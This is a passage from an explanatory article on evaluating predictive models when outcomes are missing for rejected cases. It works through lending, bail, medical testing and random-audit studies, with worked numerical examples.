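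Bücker argues that this was bound to happen. A lender trying to predict default will use any feature that helps, so it is unlikely to have ignored a useful one. A more promising approach is to find something that affects the decision but not the outcome, such as whether an applicant happened to get a lenient or a strict loan officer.

### Reject inference in lending

"Reject inference" is lenders' term for estimating how refused applicants would have behaved. They have mostly used it to build models, by adding refused applicants to the training data with invented outcomes. The crudest method counts all of them as defaulters. Another uses a model built on accepted applicants to predict each refused applicant's risk of default, and counts those above a cutoff as defaulters.

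A more careful method, called parcelling, sorts refused applicants into bands by score and assumes a default rate for each. If 10% of accepted applicants in a band defaulted, the lender might assume 15% for the refused. This allows for unrecorded reasons for refusal, but only if the lender chooses the right increase. Another method, based on the work of the economist James Heckman, models the decision and the outcome together. It can estimate the effect of unrecorded reasons from the data, but it depends on assumptions about the statistical distribution of unrecorded factors.

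Few researchers have been able to test these methods properly, because the outcomes of refused applicants are missing from their test data too. Kozodoi had an unusual set of microloan data from Monedo, which lent to customers in Spain. After scoring applications, Monedo had accepted 39,579 and refused 18,047. It had also granted 1,967 loans without scoring the applicants, to get a fair sample. In that sample, 66% of borrowers fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those accepted after scoring.

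Reject inference helped only a little when used to build a model. A model trained on accepted applicants alone had an AUC of 0.798 on the fair sample. Counting all refused applicants as defaulters lowered the AUC to 0.668. Heckman's method, parcelling and reweighting each raised it to about 0.804, and a new method that assigns assumed outcomes to only some of the refused applicants reached 0.817.

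Estimating the AUC from accepted applicants alone gave a typical error of 0.123, large enough to confuse a mediocre model with a very good one. Reweighting did no better, with an error of 0.128. Poor overlap is the more likely explanation, since reweighting cannot represent kinds of applicant that the lender never accepted. Unrecorded reasons for approval decisions were probably not the main problem, because Monedo's approval process was fully automated.

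A method that Kozodoi calls Bayesian evaluation reduced the error to 0.011. It takes each refused applicant's probability of default from an earlier model, such as the one the lender used to refuse them, and uses that probability to draw a random outcome for the applicant. It then calculates the AUC for accepted and refused applicants together, and averages the result over many repetitions of the draw. In simulations, the method was more accurate than ignoring refused applicants even when the earlier model's probabilities were badly distorted.

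The result is impressive, but it comes from one lender, and the method relies on the earlier model being roughly right about the applicants it refused. If a lender used the method to check the model that supplied the probabilities, that model would appear perfectly calibrated among refused applicants, because the method draws their outcomes from that model's scores. A new model that corrected the old one's mistakes could also look worse than it was. Monedo could rule out these problems only because it had made 1,967 loans regardless of score.

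### Verification bias in diagnostic testing

Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate a test or a risk model. A doctor may need to do a biopsy to learn whether a patient has cancer, and doctors are more likely to order one for patients the model flagged. If researchers calculate accuracy from the biopsied patients alone, the result will have verification bias. Here is an invented example with 1,000 patients.

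| Model's result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancer found | Estimated cancers among all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 160 | 80 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 800 | 80 | 4 | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 240 | 84 | 140 |

Among biopsied patients, the model flagged 80 of the 84 with cancer and left 76 of the 156 without cancer unflagged, so its sensitivity seems to be 95% and its specificity 49%. But doctors biopsied 80% of flagged patients and 10% of the others. The correction applies the cancer rates observed in biopsied patients, 50% for flagged and 5% for unflagged, to everyone in each group. Sensitivity falls to 71% (100 of 140) and specificity rises to 88% (760 of 860). The positive predictive value stays at 50% because it is calculated only from flagged patients.

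Doctors biopsy few of the people whom the model doesn't flag, so most of the cancers it misses never appear in the records, and sensitivity measured among biopsied patients is too high. The bias ran the other way in the loan example, where sensitivity among accepted applicants was too low because the loan officers accepted few of the people whom the model flagged.

The corrected sensitivity can depend heavily on a few cases. Each biopsied patient in the unflagged row represents ten patients, so the estimate of 40 cancers is based on only four that doctors found. If they had happened to find two, the estimated sensitivity would have been 83%, and if they had found eight, it would have been 56%.

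The correction also assumes that, among patients with the same result from the model, those who had a biopsy were as likely to have cancer as those who didn't. But doctors probably chose the 80 unflagged patients for biopsy because of symptoms. If only 1% of the other 720 have cancer, the unflagged group has about 11 cancers instead of 40, and the model's true sensitivity is 90%. Researchers can reduce this problem by recording symptoms and making the correction separately for patients with and without them, but they can't correct for suspicions that doctors didn't record.

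### ROC curves from selected cases

An ROC curve shows a model's sensitivity at each level of specificity as the threshold changes, and the AUC is the area under this curve. Cook (2016), in *ROC curves and nonrandom data*, shows that an AUC calculated from selected cases can be misleading, even though it measures only how well the model ranks them.

Cook trained a model on two-thirds of a set of 4,898 expert-rated white wines to predict which ones were good. Its AUC on the remaining 1,665 wines was 0.83. Cook then imagined that the experts had time to taste only half of these, and chose the half that the model rated most highly. On those wines the AUC was 0.60. Selecting by score had already separated the wines that were easy to tell apart, and those left in the test had similar scores. A lender that accepts only applicants with low risk scores should expect a similar drop when it calculates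 the AUC from its own loans.

To correct for this, Cook assumes that each case has an underlying tendency to be positive, and that this tendency and the model's scores follow a joint normal distribution. Cook estimates their correlation from the selected cases alone and uses it to derive an ROC curve for all cases. For the wines, the corrected AUC was 0.81. The scores were visibly non-normal, so the method can tolerate some departure from its assumption, though one set of wines can't show how much.

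The direction of the error is harder to predict when something other than the model selected the cases. In Cook's simulations of a model with a true AUC of 0.83, another accurate model chose half the cases for the test. The measured AUC rose to 0.94 when the two models' scores were unrelated and fell to 0.68 when they were correlated.

Other measures can be wrong in a different direction from the AUC. Kozodoi simulated a lender that wanted to know the default rate among the 20% to 40% of applicants with the lowest risk scores. The rate was 1.4% when calculated from previously accepted applicants, but 21% among new applicants. The accepted applicants were the safest part of the population, so the best third of them were far safer than the best third of everyone who applies. A lender that calculated both its AUC and its default rate from accepted applicants could therefore underestimate both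 how well its model ranks people and how much it will lose.

### Using a known base rate

Knowing the base rate would solve much of the lender's problem. If 22% of all 1,000 applicants would default, there are 220 defaulters. Of these, 60 are among the accepted, so d must be 160 and sensitivity 73%. Small errors in the base rate change sensitivity only slightly: a base rate of 20% would give 70%, and one of 24% would give 75%. But lenders rarely know the base rate, because nobody has made the same loan to everyone. Doctors are in a better position, since public health agencies estimate how common many diseases are in the whole population.

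Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023) applied this idea to breast cancer in *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing*. They used data on 54,746 women aged 45 or younger from the UK Biobank, a large health study. About 51% of the women had a mammogram in the following ten years, and 3% of those tested were diagnosed with breast cancer. The researchers set the rate for all the women at 2%, based on national statistics, which implies a rate of about 1% among untested women.

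This gives only an average for the untested women. To estimate individual risks, the researchers built a Bayesian model. In the model, each woman's risk depends on seven recorded features and on something unrecorded, such as symptoms that a doctor noticed. Her chance of being tested rises with her risk. Some features, including age and race, can also affect that chance directly, because of screening policies and unequal access to care. The researchers assumed that the remaining features affect testing only through risk. For example, a patient's height generally shouldn't influence whether she has a cancer test unless it affects her risk of cancer.

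Among tested women, 6.0% of the fifth with the highest estimated risk had cancer, compared with 1.8% of the fifth with the lowest. The researchers could also check the untested women who came back for a later visit. Among these women, 4.1% of the highest-risk fifth were diagnosed during follow-up, compared with 1.6% of the lowest-risk fifth. The AUC was 0.63 for both the tested women and these untested women, similar to established models that use the same kind of information. This is better evidence than most such studies have, but women who return for a visit may differ from those who don't, and the diagnoses came from a later period than the one the model was built to predict.

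When the researchers removed the 2% constraint, the model's estimate of breast cancer risk rose and then fell with age, which contradicts decades of medical evidence. The UK invites women for routine screening from age 50, so younger women who have mammograms are often at unusually high risk. The model applied too much of that risk to untested young women, so it overestimated how many of them had cancer.

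An incorrect base rate would distort the results, so the rate has to fit the people in the data. Volunteers in a health study, for example, may be healthier than the national population. The Bayesian model can allow for some uncertainty about the rate by using a range instead of a single figure.

### Expert judgement as a substitute outcome

If no outside figure is available, an institution can ask experts what they think would have happened. De-Arteaga and colleagues do this indirectly, by looking for cases on which experts agree. They train a model to predict the human decision, which is recorded for every case. If the model gives a case less than a 5% chance of being accepted, they assume the experts were right to reject it and fill in the missing outcome to match. They can then reweight the remaining cases, because the accepted and rejected cases among them have some overlap.

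One study tested filling in missing outcomes on 83,311 reports of possible child maltreatment in Allegheny County from 2010 to 2014. Call workers decided which reports to investigate, and the outcome was whether the child went into care within 730 days. On the real data, the filled-in outcomes made little difference to measured accuracy, because few of the rejected reports had a low enough chance of investigation for their outcomes to be filled in.

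The researchers then altered the data so that workers rejected many more reports and were always right to do so. A model trained only on investigated reports did badly on the rejected ones, but this showed up only in a test that included the filled-in outcomes. The usual test can therefore miss a serious failure. Because the researchers built the workers' correctness into the data, the result isn't evidence that call workers are right when they agree. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that experts can agree because they share a mistaken belief or a prejudice. The method also can't show that a model is better than the experts on these cases, since it counts any disagreement as the model's error.

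Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, used explicit expert opinions about patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. Doctors want to know whether such a patient would wake up if treatment continued. If they expect not, they may withdraw life support, and the patient's death then doesn't show whether they were right. A model that counts all these deaths as failures to recover will largely learn to predict when doctors withdraw treatment.

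Of the 2,497 patients in the study, 1,429 had an unknown outcome because doctors had limited their treatment or another fatal condition, such as multiple organ failure, had intervened. Three to five experts read a summary of each of these cases. They chose from seven ranges to estimate the patient's chance of regaining consciousness and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued. The other 1,068 patients had known outcomes, and 726 of them recovered.

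The researchers measured accuracy separately for the two groups. For patients with known outcomes, they calculated the AUC and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (lower is better). For the rest, they calculated the average gap between the model's probability and the experts' average estimate. They compared neural networks trained with different weights on poor outcomes and on the experts' estimates.

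| Training | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate weight on experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Heavy weight on experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The AUC is almost the same for all three, so a hospital that looked only at AUC would have no reason to prefer one. But the network trained on known outcomes gave patients without a known outcome much higher chances of recovery than the experts did. The network with heavy weight on the experts agreed with them closely because it gave nearly everyone a low chance, including many patients who recovered. Its Brier score is worse than the 0.22 that a model would get by giving every patient with a known outcome the same 68% chance.

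Nobody can tell which of these networks is most accurate for the 1,429 patients. Patients whose treatment continued probably had better prospects from the start, so a model trained only on them may well be too optimistic about the others. But the experts may share the pessimism that led the treating doctors to withdraw life support. Shen and colleagues therefore treat the experts' estimates as evidence of what experts believe, and a small gap between a network's predictions and those estimates as a measure of agreement with the experts.

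## Learning about rejected cases from decision-makers who accept more

Experts can only estimate how a rejected person would have behaved, but differences between decision-makers sometimes provide better evidence. A lenient judge might release a defendant whom a strict judge would detain, and the court then learns whether that defendant returns for trial. If the court assigns cases to judges at random, the people a lenient judge releases will include some just like those a strict judge detains.

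Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, treat the judge as an instrumental variable, which is something that affects a decision but has no other connection with the outcome. This requires judges to release defendants with the same records at different rates. Among those defendants, which judge they get must be unrelated to their risk. The judge must also affect the outcome only through the release decision, which would not be true if one judge's stern warnings made defendants more likely to return to court.

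### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced a method called contraction, which uses differences in leniency between human decision-makers to compare a model with them. Suppose that judges A and B each hear 100 randomly assigned defendants, and that a released defendant "fails" by missing court or committing a new crime. Judge A releases 90, of whom 18 fail. Judge B releases 70, of whom 12 fail. The comparison has four steps.

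1. Take the 90 defendants whom A released. The court knows all their outcomes.
2. Rank them by the model's risk score.
3. Remove the riskiest 20, so that 70 remain, as many as B released. Ten of these 20 had failed.
4. Count the failures among the remaining 70 and compare them with B's.

| | Released | Failed | Did not fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 90 | 18 | 72 |
| Judge B | 70 | 12 | 58 |
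| Judge A, then the model | 70 | 8 | 62 |

At the same release rate, the model leaves 8 failures and B leaves 12. Removing 20 of A's releases at random would have left about 14, so B did a little better than random removal and the model much better. With only 100 defendants per judge, a gap of four failures could easily be due to chance. The same rates with 2,000 defendants per judge would be strong evidence of a real difference.

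Contraction can also show how much detention a model might avoid. If six of the first ten people the model removed had failed, 12 failures would remain, the same as for B. But only 20 of the 100 defendants would be detained, compared with B's 30.

The method doesn't need to fill in any missing outcomes, because the ten people A detained stay in detention throughout and everyone else has a known outcome. So unlike reweighting, it works even if A relied on something missing from the records, such as how a defendant behaved in court.

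### What contraction assumes

It matters most that cases are assigned to judges by chance. If A sat in a court that handled minor offences, A's defendants would be safer than B's from the start, and researchers would wrongly credit the model for the difference. Where cases go to whichever judge is on duty, researchers can compare judges who sat in the same court at about the same time, and check that their defendants had similar records. This makes a hidden difference between the groups less likely but can't rule one out.

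Choosing the most lenient judge after seeing the data can also introduce bias. A judge may have the highest release rate partly because the defendants they saw that year happened to be unusually safe. Pooling cases from several lenient judges reduces this problem and gives a larger sample.

Another assumption is that the judges differ only in leniency. In the third row of the table, A chose the first 10 people to detain and the model chose the next 20. If A is unusually good at spotting dangerous defendants, A's skill accounts for some of the advantage over B, and a model working alone might do worse.

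How much worse depends on how often the model disagrees with A. Suppose the model can detain any 30 of the 100, and it would detain six of A's ten and release the other four. It would then detain 24 of the people A released instead of 20. If one of the extra four had failed, seven failures would remain among the 66 people whom both A and the model would release. The four whom only A detained would add between zero and four, for a total of 7 to 11, which is still below B's 12. But if the model would release eight of A's ten, and two of the extra eight people it detained had failed, the total would be anywhere from 6 to 14, which could be lower or higher than B's.

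Contraction also can't evaluate a policy that releases more people than the most lenient judge did. For example, if that judge releases half of all defendants, the method can't test a policy that would release 60%. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that this approach relies on cases where decision-makers disagree, so it can't help with cases that all of them reject. A court may not need to know about those people if it intends to keep detaining them, but a lender that hopes to find good borrowers among applicants whom every loan officer refuses would have to accept some of them at random to learn whether they repay.

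### The New York bail study

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known use of this approach. It studied bail decisions for about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Cases reached judges almost at random, so the researchers could start with the defendants whom lenient judges released and use a model to choose which of those to detain as well.

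In one simulation, using the model's predictions reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

These two figures come from the simulation, which re-ranked all defendants by predicted risk, including those whom judges had jailed, so it had to use estimated outcomes for the jailed. A critic can argue that judges jailed these people for good reasons that the records don't show, in which case releasing them would lead to more crime than the simulation predicts. This objection applies less to contraction, which uses only known outcomes. Contraction is the main reason to believe that the model ranks defendants better than the judges do, but it is weaker support for the exact size of the gains.

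Another objection is that judges may care about something other than the outcome the model predicts. A judge who cares mostly about violence, or about racial inequity, could do well by that standard but look bad at preventing crime in general. Kleinberg and colleagues checked other outcomes to address this. In their simulations, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the same gains were possible while reducing racial disparities. This answers the objection for the aims they measured, but a judge might have others, such as sparing a defendant the loss of a job.

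All these results also assume that someone acts on the model's ranking. They don't show what would happen if judges saw the scores but could ignore them.

### From differences in leniency to a base rate

Differences between judges can also help to estimate how many of all defendants would fail if released. Per 100 defendants, Judge A released 20 more than Judge B and had six more failures. If A released everyone B would have released, plus 20 more, those 20 failed at a rate of 30%. A judge who released everyone would release ten more people than A. If those ten also failed at a rate of 30%, they would add three failures to A's 18, giving an estimated base rate of 21%.

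The judges' records don't show that the line stays straight. The last ten people could be the most dangerous, since even A, the more lenient judge, detained them. Without assuming a straight line, A's cases show only that the base rate is between 18% (if none of the ten would fail) and 28% (if all of them would). B's cases alone would give a range of 12% to 42%. A third judge who released 98 of 100 people, with 22 failures, would narrow the range to between 22% and 24%, so the estimate would depend little on extrapolation.

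Chen and colleagues show that bounds of this kind, which take the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit from any judge, are the best available without further assumptions about the missing outcomes. Chance assignment alone therefore doesn't determine a model's accuracy. They also give a condition under which it does. For defendants with the same recorded features, the probability of failure is then

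Cov(DY, Z) / Cov(D, Z),

where Z identifies the judge, D is 1 if the judge releases the defendant, and Y is 1 if the released defendant fails. With two judges, this is the difference in failures divided by the difference in releases: 6/20, or 30%.

If all 200 defendants had the same recorded features, a base rate of 30% would be impossible, because A's cases show that it is at most 28%. The formula gives the failure rate among the extra people A released, and using that as the base rate assumes they are typical of everyone. They won't be typical if judges use unrecorded information to release the safest people first, as a competent judge would. The formula would hold if, for example, the records contained everything relevant to the outcome, or if each judge's leniency added the same amount to every defendant's chance of release. Chen and colleagues consider such conditions too strong for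 many real settings.

Even the 30% depends on the judges agreeing about whom to release first. Suppose B's 70 releases included five people whom A would have detained. A would then have released 25 people whom B would have detained, and the difference of six failures is the number of failures among those 25 minus the number among the five. With the same counts for both judges, the failure rate among the 25 could be anywhere from 24%, if none of the five failed, to 44%, if all five did.

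Chen and colleagues tested both approaches for training a model, using 10,459 home loans with known outcomes. They simulated ten loan officers, assigned the applications to them at random, and hid the outcomes of the loans that each officer refused. Training the model to limit its worst possible error within the bounds made it more accurate than using the formula did, even when they generated the decisions so that the formula would be exact. This is probably because the formula divides by the difference in leniency, so a little noise changes the answer a great deal when that difference is small.

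Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, used the near-random assignment of New York City bail judges to build fairer models. They trace algorithmic discrimination to recorded features that differ systematically between groups of people who would behave the same way. For example, suppose there are two groups of 100 people, all of whom would return to court, and 30 people in the first group have a previous arrest but only ten in the second do. A model that recommends detention for anyone with a previous arrest will recommend it for three times as many people in the first group.

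Measuring this disparity requires knowing how many people in each group would return to court, including those whom judges detained. Arnold and colleagues estimated this from variation in how often judges release people, then removed the measured disparity from the features the model uses. Their new models eliminated this form of discrimination and also predicted more accurately, because the same method corrected for the missing outcomes.

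### Testing for heart attacks

In medicine, some outcomes appear in the records whether or not a doctor orders a test. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) used such outcomes to study how emergency doctors test for heart attacks. They built a model of each patient's risk and compared its predictions with the doctors' decisions. Doctors tested many patients whom the model rated as low risk and who did not benefit, and left many high-risk patients untested.

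The doctors might have had good reasons to leave those patients untested, based on seeing them in person, that were not available to the model. But some triage teams order more tests than others, so a patient's chance of being tested depends partly on which shift is working when the patient arrives. If the doctors were right about the untested patients, similar patients who arrived during a high-testing shift should have fared no differently.

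Among the 1–2% of patients at highest risk, those who arrive on a high-testing shift are 32% less likely to die over the next year, according to slides by Obermeyer on the website of MPOG (2023), a research group in anaesthesia. In an earlier draft of the study, Mullainathan and Obermeyer reported that extra testing greatly reduced adverse events, but only in high-risk patients.

This is good evidence that the model identifies patients whom doctors wrongly overlook, though it doesn't test the model's calibration. The 32% may also partly reflect other differences between shifts, such as faster treatment. Low-risk patients didn't benefit, which is some evidence against that explanation, but faster treatment might also help only the sickest.

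According to the same slides, low-testing doctors and hospitals cut valuable tests as well as wasteful ones. This casts doubt on the idea that decision-makers differ only in leniency, because teams that simply required a higher risk before ordering a test would drop only the least useful tests. Extrapolating from low-testing to high-testing teams is therefore risky if it assumes that both rank patients in the same way.

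### A randomised trial in Dane County

A court can also randomise whether the judge sees a risk score, while the judge still makes every decision. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The score was the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that a person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the ratings into a recommendation to require cash bail or to release the person without a deposit.

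The researchers used interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge didn't see it, and in 24% when the judge did. The judge therefore paid some attention to the advice but still often rejected it.

Nobody knows how the people required to pay bail would have behaved without it, so the number of unnecessary bail decisions is unknown in both halves of the trial. But the difference between the halves can still be calculated, as it can for judges A and B. Out of 100 defendants each, A released 72 people who did not fail and B released 58. Because defendants were assigned by chance, both judges had about the same number of people who would not fail if released, so B must have detained about 14 more of them. B also avoided six failures. If unnecessary detentions and failures are equally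 bad, B made about eight more mistakes than A.

B's approach is better than A's only if an unnecessary detention is less than 6/14, or 43%, as bad as a failure. The same reasoning applies to contraction. A model can make fewer mistakes than a strict judge at that judge's release rate without improving on a lenient judge. The model in the earlier table made eight fewer mistakes than B. But it made as many as A, because it prevented ten of A's failures by detaining ten more people who would not have failed.

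D'Amour shows that this method uses the same two quantities as the earlier research on selective labels: the acceptance rate and the rate of failures among all cases. If an unnecessary rejection is ℓ times as harmful as a failure, the change in total harm is (1 + ℓ) times the change in the failure rate, minus ℓ times the change in the acceptance rate. An institution already tracking both rates in a randomised trial can therefore keep doing so. To use the formula, it must choose a value for ℓ, which is useful because the two errors harm different people. A lender loses money on a bad loan, while refusing a good borrower mostly harms the applicant.

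In Dane County, showing the judge the recommendation made no statistically significant difference to the rate of mistakes, and the estimates were fairly precise. When the researchers looked for cases in which the recommendation would help, they found that showing it only for defendants with a warning for violence and relatively high scores on the other two risks would reduce mistakes about new crime by about one percentage point.

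The same judge handled cases with and without the recommendation. If seeing it in some cases had changed how the judge approached all of them, the trial would have underestimated the recommendation's effect. The researchers limited their analysis to first arrests partly to make such carry-over less likely.

### Comparing the judge with the score alone

The score alone did not decide bail for any defendant in the trial. But as D'Amour notes, an analyst can run an algorithm on any past case, which is impossible with a judge. The analyst can therefore see what the score would have recommended in every case, and outcomes are missing only where the judge set bail. Here are the 943 cases in which the judge did not see the recommendation.

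| | Score recommends release | Score recommends bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge releases | 510 | 195 |
| Judge sets bail | 89 | 149 |

Whether the score or the judge made fewer mistakes depends only on the 284 people they disagreed about. The outcomes are known for the 195 whom the judge released but not for the other 89. If 5% of the 195 committed a violent crime, which was the rate in the whole study, the score would be right about ten of them and wrong about 185. It would make 175 more mistakes than the judge on this group, and 86 more overall even if it was right about all of the other 89. But if a third of the 195 missed a court date, the score would make only 65 more mistakes on them, and the 89 unknown cases could reverse the result.

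The actual findings followed this pattern. Using the score alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary bail decisions than the judge made. The score's overall rate of mistakes was significantly higher than the judge's for violent crime, while the comparison for missed court dates depended on how heavily each kind of mistake was weighted. The judge was clearly preferable if an unnecessary bail decision was considered at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date, or at least 0.35 times as bad as a violent crime. The score was not clearly preferable at any relative weight between 0.01 and 100.

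This result need not contradict the New York study, because the two studies compared different things. Kleinberg and colleagues could hold the jailing rate constant, so any improvement over the judges had to come from ranking defendants better. The Dane County formula recommended bail in 36% of the cases in the table, whereas the judge set it in 25%. Much of the formula's poor result could come from a threshold that was too strict, and the same score might do better with a higher one. The New York model was also a different algorithm, trained on a different city's data.

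Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested Llama 3, a language model from 2024, by giving it the same information about each defendant and asking for a decision. It too was harsher than the judge and made more mistakes overall. The test covered only one model with one prompt, and it is weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

The trial's analysis counts bail as correct whenever the person would have failed if released without it. But some people will miss court whether or not they pay bail, so requiring it from them counts as a success even though it prevents nothing. A larger sample would not fix this. Cash bail also differs from detention, since some people pay it and go home. To separate the failures that bail prevents from those it doesn't, researchers need to know how each person would behave under both decisions, which takes stronger assumptions.

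### Combining two groups of decisions

Two randomised groups can narrow the range for an algorithm that neither used. D'Amour explains this with two loan policies, one cautious and one permissive. Here is a version with invented numbers. A new model would lend to 60 of every 100 applicants, and the lender has randomly assigned applicants to officers who follow one policy or the other.

| Outcomes among the model's 60 | Repaid | Defaulted | Refused, so unknown |
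|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious officers | 43 | 2 | 15 |
| Permissive officers | 41 | 7 | 12 |

Apart from chance variation, both rows describe the same kind of applicants. The first row shows that at least 43 of the model's 60 borrowers would repay, and the second shows that at least seven would default. No borrower can do both, so only ten outcomes remain unknown, and between seven and 17 of the 60 would default. Using only the permissive officers, as in the earlier approach of comparing a model with the most lenient decision-maker, would leave 12 outcomes unknown and a range of seven to 19 defaults.

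The lender can't add up everyone either group of officers accepted. Nobody knows how many of the 41 who repaid under the permissive policy are the kind of applicant the cautious officers would also have accepted, so adding them to the 43 might count the same kind of person twice. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that no method can give a narrower range without more assumptions about how the officers decide.

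## Accepting or testing some cases at random

Random acceptance means accepting, releasing or testing some cases at random, against the model's advice, to learn their outcomes. For example, a lender can lend to a few randomly chosen applicants whom all its loan officers would refuse. The lender can't learn about these applicants by comparing loan officers.

The lender with 1,000 applicants refused the 400 whom its model rated as high risk. Suppose it lends to 40 of them, chosen at random, and 16 default. The estimated default rate among all 400 is then 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 25% to 55%. (About 95 of every 100 intervals calculated this way contain the true rate.) The interval excludes 10%, the default rate that would mean the model had no skill.

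A rate of 40% means about 160 defaulters among the 400, so the estimated sensitivity is 160/(60 + 160), or 73%. The 40 loans also narrow the range for every measure the lender could previously give only upper and lower limits for.

| Measure | Range without the sample | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | 0–100% | 40% | 25–55% |
| Base rate | 6–46% | 22% | 16–28% |
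| Sensitivity | 0–87% | 73% | 63–79% |
| Specificity | 57–100% | 69% | 64–75% |

Past records can't do this, however many there are, because loan officers may have had unrecorded reasons for their choices. A lottery doesn't depend on recorded or unrecorded features, so the 40 differ from the other 360 only by chance, which the interval allows for.

This works only if the lender makes loans to the people drawn. If staff veto some of them, or many turn the loan down, the default rate describes only those who are left.

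### How many cases to sample

To estimate a rate p to within a margin of error E, with 95% confidence, an institution needs a sample of about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E².

If the lender expects a rate near 40%, it needs 41 loans for a margin of 15 percentage points, 93 for ten points and 369 for five. Halving the margin takes four times as many loans. When the number of refused applicants is large, it hardly affects the sample size, so a lender with 400,000 refusals would also need 369 loans for a five-point margin. When the sample is a large part of the refused applicants, a correction reduces the number of loans needed from n to n / (1 + (n − 1)/N), where N is the number of refused applicants. With 400 refused applicants, 192 loans would be enough for a five-point margin.

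The formula is less useful for rare outcomes. The fraud office in the earlier example found 200 frauds among the claims its model flagged, but couldn't tell whether the other 9,500 claims contained 50 frauds or 800. If it investigated 100 of them at random, it would expect to find about eight frauds if there were 800, and most likely none or one if there were 50. When a random sample of n cases contains no frauds, the true rate is probably below about 3/n. Finding none in a sample of 300 would therefore suggest a rate below 1%, which means fewer than 95 missed frauds and a sensitivity of at least 68% (200 of 295).

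### When some cases are more likely to be chosen

An institution may want to accept a smaller share of its riskiest cases. Suppose the lender divides the 400 applicants into two risk bands and lends at random to one in five of the lower-risk band and one in ten of the higher-risk band.

| Predicted risk | Applicants | Accepted by lot | Defaulted | Weight | Estimated defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
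| High | 300 | 60 | 18 | 5 | 90 |
| Very high | 100 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 70 |
| All | 400 | 70 | 25 | | 160 |

The raw default rate is 25 of 70, or 36%, which is too low because the sample contains too few of the riskiest applicants. Weighting each case by 1/π, where π is its chance of selection, corrects this and gives a total of 160 defaults, or 40%. The same weights work for calibration and the AUC, with a weight of 1 for applicants the lender would have accepted anyway.

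This doesn't depend on a doubtful assumption, as reweighting the loan officers' past decisions does, because the lender set the chances itself and gave every applicant some chance. The lender must record those chances at the time of the draw. Very small chances make the estimate unstable. Here, seven defaults among ten loans account for 70 of the estimated 160.

### The cost in extra defaults

The 40 random loans led to 16 defaults, about 12 more than the same number of loans to low-risk applicants would have. Suppose a repaid loan earns £500 and a default loses £3,000. The random loans then lose £36,000 overall, compared with a profit of £90,000 on the 600 ordinary ones. With these figures, lending is profitable only if fewer than one borrower in seven (about 14%) defaults. The whole interval for the default rate, 25% to 55%, is above that, so the lender has good evidence that it was right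 to refuse these people.

If the true rate had been 10%, the 40 loans would have made about £6,000. The lender would also have had evidence that refusing all 400 meant giving up about £60,000. Random acceptance therefore costs most when the model is good and may pay for itself when it is bad.

Monedo, the microlender whose data Kozodoi used, made 1,967 loans to applicants it had not scored. About 530 more of these loans went bad than would have among the same number of ordinary loans. A lender could reduce its losses by offering smaller loans to the applicants it picks at random, but it would then learn only how they repay smaller loans.

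### Medical students and pilots

Institutions are sometimes forced to accept people they would have rejected. In 1979, the University of Texas Medical School at Houston interviewed and ranked about 800 applicants and chose 150 from roughly the top 350. The state legislature then required it to admit 50 more. Most of the better-ranked applicants had gone elsewhere by then, so the school took people ranked between about 700 and 800. *Medical School Performance of Initially Rejected Students* (DeVaul and colleagues, 1987) found no meaningful difference in drop-out rates or performance between the initially accepted and initially rejected students through the first year after medical school.

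The ranking therefore seems to have predicted very little among applicants good enough to get an interview. The result is not evidence about applicants the school never interviewed, and 50 students is a small group. If 10% of both groups had dropped out, the 95% interval for the difference in dropout rates would still have run from about −10 to +10 percentage points. The school also didn't choose the 50 by lottery, but few other schools had wanted them, so if anything they should have done worse.

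The US Army Air Forces got the opposite result when they tested how they selected pilots in 1943. They scored applicants from 1 to 9 on a set of written and coordination tests. Some officers objected to an experiment, arguing that the tests seemed to be working and a study might reveal serious defects. The Army still sent 1,143 men to pilot training whatever their scores, provided they passed the physical examination.

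| Test score | Entered training | Graduated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 442 | 16 | 4% |
| 4–6 | 502 | 136 | 27% |
| 7–9 | 199 | 113 | 57% |
| All | 1,143 | 265 | 23% |

The tests ranked the men very well. The Army didn't tell the training schools which men were in the experiment, and the men's service records did not contain their scores, so instructors couldn't fail a man because of a low score.

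The experiment also makes it possible to calculate how many potential graduates a strict threshold would exclude, which can't be done using only the records of men who passed it. From October 1944, the Army required a score of at least 7. In the experimental group, that rule would have reduced the number of failures from 878 to 86 but would also have turned away 152 of the 265 men who graduated.

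### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses models to choose which tax returns to audit, so its ordinary audits provide little information about the returns the models don't select. It also audits a sample chosen partly at random, through its National Research Program. The results help it update the models and estimate the "tax gap", the tax that people owe but don't pay on time.

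The programme's history gives some idea of what happens without random audits. In 1995, after a congressional hearing about the burden on taxpayers, the IRS came under pressure to stop the programme's predecessor. In *Compensate Taxpayers for “No Change” National Research Program Audits*, the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), an independent office within the IRS, reports that the IRS could then no longer update its selection formulas, which probably meant less revenue and more audits of people who had paid the right tax.

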